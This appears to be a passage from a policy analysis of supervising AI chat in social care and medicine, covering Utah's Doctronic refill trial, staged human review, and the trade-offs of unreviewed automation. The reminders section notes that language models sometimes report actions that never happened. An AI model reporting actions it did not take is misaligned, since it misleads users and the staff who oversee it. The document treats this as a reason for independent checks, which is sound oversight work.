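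Fierce Healthcare also gives results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they didn't agree, they asked for more information, and a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of cases at least one of the two doctors thought the renewal appropriate. The second review could raise the 91% figure but not lower it, because the second doctor apparently saw only the cases that the first had questioned. For a fair test, the second doctor would also have needed to see some renewals that the first had approved.

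Without review, about six or seven of every 100 requests would have gone to the pharmacy even though a doctor would have wanted more information. In about two of them, neither doctor would have approved the renewal on the information available. TechTarget reports that the software escalated the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors judged 31% of the clinical escalations overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, who co-founded Doctronic, said the company could tune the system to approve more. Some patients would then get their medicine sooner, but the earlier results would no longer describe the system in use.

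The sample was small and the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months into the trial, records no reports of serious safety incidents. It also notes that outside testers had found weaknesses a hostile user might exploit, and that no robust evidence of benefit existed yet. A clinician had to authorise every prescription in that period, so the absence of reported incidents is little evidence of how the software would perform alone. The trial was still in its first phase seven months after the launch.

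In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, called on the state to suspend it. The board argued that every refill needs a clinical reassessment, without which patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day, saying that a doctor was already reviewing every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That was a good reason to continue the first phase, but it didn't answer the board's objection to later phases. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians.

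Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticises the thin evidence before launch, the lack of a plan for independent evaluation, and terms of service in which Doctronic disclaimed liability. The independent review has since begun, and the office now says companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must insure themselves or cover claims from their own funds. The paper also objects that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on the rest of their health, and that an automated renewal removes that occasion. This is harder to fix, but the agreement limits the number of renewals before a patient must see a clinician, which should prevent the longest gaps.

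### Staged release for a council's chat

The invented council could borrow Utah's structure and publish the pass marks.

| Stage | What staff read | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Every reply before it goes out, for 100 conversations a week | 500 conversations without a dangerous draft, and at most 8 of 300 test disclosures missed |
| A sample | All flagged conversations as alerts arrive, and 200 random ones a week | 2,600 random conversations without a dangerous reply, and the disclosure test again |
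| Exceptions | All flagged conversations as alerts arrive, and 50 random ones a week | No further stage, but weekly tests continue |

The first stage takes five weeks and about ten hours of review a week. Reviewers should judge the user's message before they see the draft, so the draft doesn't influence them. After a clean result, the chat could still go dangerously wrong in up to 0.6% of conversations, or 312 a year at full traffic. The second stage takes 13 weeks and lowers that bound to about 60 a year. A short, clean trial is a poor reason to stop checking, because a chat that goes dangerously wrong once in 1,000 conversations has a 61% chance of passing the first stage but only a 7% chance of passing the second.

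Utah's amended rule suggests moving each subject and language through the stages separately. English answers about blue badges might reach the third stage while Urdu answers about hospital discharge are still in the first.

The chat should return to the first stage, with full review, after a dangerous reply, a failed disclosure test or a change of model. By then the service handles 1,000 conversations a week and no longer has the 100 staff hours needed to review them, so it can return to full review only by handling fewer conversations. After a failure, the council could restart at 100 conversations a week and direct everyone else to the phone line. After a change of model, it could send 100 conversations a week to the new model, with review, and leave the rest with the old one.

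The first two stages together take 18 weeks. If the supplier replaced its model every three months, no version would reach the third stage. The contract should require the supplier to keep each version available for at least a year.

### Automating the questions but not the advice

Google's guardrailed AMIE, a version of its medical assistant, asks patients about their symptoms and history but may not give them individual medical advice. It drafts a summary, possible diagnoses and a plan, and a doctor edits and approves these before the patient receives them. In a test that Google published in 2025, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. The system took histories and drafted plans better than clinicians working under the same restriction, although the researchers warned that those clinicians weren't used to working that way.

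With this design, the reviewer in the invented service would check one final answer per conversation instead of six replies. At three minutes per answer, this would take 50 hours a week instead of 100, and the reviewer would see the whole conversation. Brodeur and colleagues used a related check in their clinic study, where the supervising physician spoke to each patient straight after the chat and corrected any errors.

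The user has to wait for the answer until a member of staff is free, so the design works best for requests that are not urgent. The questions still go out unreviewed, and a chat that asks the woman about her mother's stairs but never about food can miss the danger just as easily.

### Four cases

All four tasks below could have a random audit and a person with the power to stop the chat. They differ on the other six conditions.

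| Condition | Opening hours and eligibility | Sorting assessment requests | Evening emotional support | Reminders and care visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Errors that people notice and can undo | Hours yes, eligibility only partly | Rarely | Rarely | Small reminder changes yes, cancelled visits no |
| Measured miss rate | Yes, with test messages | Yes, against experienced staff | Partly, for suicide and self-harm | Yes, with test requests |
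| Comparison with the human service | Yes | Yes | Difficult where none exists | Yes |
| Staffed handover | In office hours | In office hours | Only with evening staff | When the visits desk is open |
| Easy way to reach a person | In office hours | In office hours | Only with evening staff | When the visits desk is open |

**Opening hours and eligibility information.** A council can defend unreviewed answers about opening hours now, provided that a risk classifier checks every message and someone answers its alerts. Bradford's contact-centre staff and visiting social workers also use Annie, which gives the council a better chance of noticing errors. General information about eligibility is defensible too, but the chat shouldn't tell anyone that they don't qualify, because a person who is wrongly told "no" may never apply, and nobody will discover the mistake. It can explain the rules and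 always end with how to ask for an assessment.

When software sorts requests for a care assessment, the council should keep a person in every decision. Staff handle these requests over days or weeks, so review doesn't leave a user waiting at the screen, which is the usual argument against it. Suppose 200 requests arrive in a week, 20 of them urgent, and the software flags 18 urgent ones and nine others. If staff read those 27 first and the other 173 later the same day, most urgent requests get quicker attention, and staff still have a chance to spot the two that the software missed. Reading all 200 at three minutes each takes ten hours. A chat like guardrailed AMIE could gather the details, and the software could move a request up the queue, but it shouldn't be able to exclude any request from staff review.

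An open evening service that gives isolated adults emotional support without staff on duty isn't defensible today, because it has no approved text to check replies against and, unlike Grow Therapy's coach, no therapist to receive an alert.

A council could defend a small trial for people it already knows. The chat might run from six to ten each evening, with a worker on duty who can ring people and someone who checks every conversation the next morning. The evening shifts would take 28 hours a week, enough time for the same worker to make 84 phone calls of 20 minutes each. The trial should compare the chat with those calls, because the council has no reason to automate if a weekly call does more for lonely people.

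Moving a medication reminder by half an hour is defensible once the chat has passed through the stages, if a pharmacist has set the limits for each medicine. Some medicines, such as those for Parkinson's disease, depend on precise timing, so the chat should pass any request about them to a person. Ordinary software should make any change to a reminder or care visit and show the user the updated record, because language models sometimes report actions that never happened.

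Cancelling a visit is riskier than adding one, because the person may be unable to get up and correct the mistake, and the request may come from a relative who wants the care workers out of the house. Doctronic checks each patient's identity before renewing even a routine drug. A council should do at least that much, then have somebody ring the person before it cancels the visit. An unnecessary visit wastes an hour, so the chat could reasonably have more freedom to add visits than to cancel them.

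### Should any disclosure depend on software alone?

One argument against automating chat without review of each response is that software repeats its mistakes, and this argument holds even if humans are no better at spotting danger. If a classifier doesn't recognise how people in one community hint that they are going hungry, it may miss all of them, every time they write. With human advisers, someone who rings back will often get a different person, who may notice what the first one missed. There is also a moral argument that a public body owes it to anyone who says they are in danger to make sure a human knows. The Utah Medical Licensing Board took a similar position on prescription refills when it reserved them for licensed practitioners.

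Supporters of automation without review of each response point to the people who would otherwise get no answer. If a rule requires review and the council can't pay for reviewers, there will be no chat at all. The people it would have helped leave no transcripts, so no inquiry will examine what they lost because of the rule. Doctronic made a similar argument in its proposal to Utah, where all but five counties had too few primary care doctors in at least some areas. Scult and colleagues argue that reviewing every response would remove much of the value of support between therapy sessions.

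When a service is small, the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because staff could read every conversation within a day, after the replies have gone out. At two minutes each, Annie's 50 conversations a week would take an hour and 40 minutes. The invented service's 1,000 would take 33 hours, or nearly one full-time job, and Grow Therapy's 8,000 would take about seven full-time jobs. Nobody would wait for a reply, and a person would read every disclosure, though readers can miss things too and a day may be too long in an emergency. Bradford could probably afford this review now.

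For a large service, or for the hours before the reader arrives, the disagreement depends partly on facts. The most important is what happens to people who get no answer at night. Let *n* be the share of people with a disclosure who would never get help without the chat. Let *s* be the chat's sensitivity, and *k* the share of those it misses who never get help. If everyone whose disclosure it catches gets help, the chat leaves fewer people without help when

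(1 − *s*) × *k* < *n*

Suppose 20% of people would never get help without the chat (*n*). Suppose also that half of those the chat misses feel reassured and stop looking, while the other half are as likely to get help as they would have been without it. Then 60% of those it misses never get help (*k*), and the chat does more good than harm if its sensitivity is above 67%. If *n* is only 5%, because nearly everyone rings again in the morning, the sensitivity must be above 90%. A council could estimate *n* by ringing people who hung up outside office hours and asking what they did next, and *k* by tracing people whose disclosures came to light only in the random audit. Nobody seems to have published either figure for social care.

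Even with both figures, some people would still disagree. Under the first set of assumptions, if a chat catches 90% of 100 people with a disclosure, six never get help, compared with 20 without the chat. Some of those six would have found help if a fluent reply hadn't reassured them. Someone who only counts how many people go without help will choose the chat, but someone who thinks a council is more responsible for people its own system misled than for people it never answered may still refuse it, particularly if the six are mostly people who find it hard to say plainly what is wrong.
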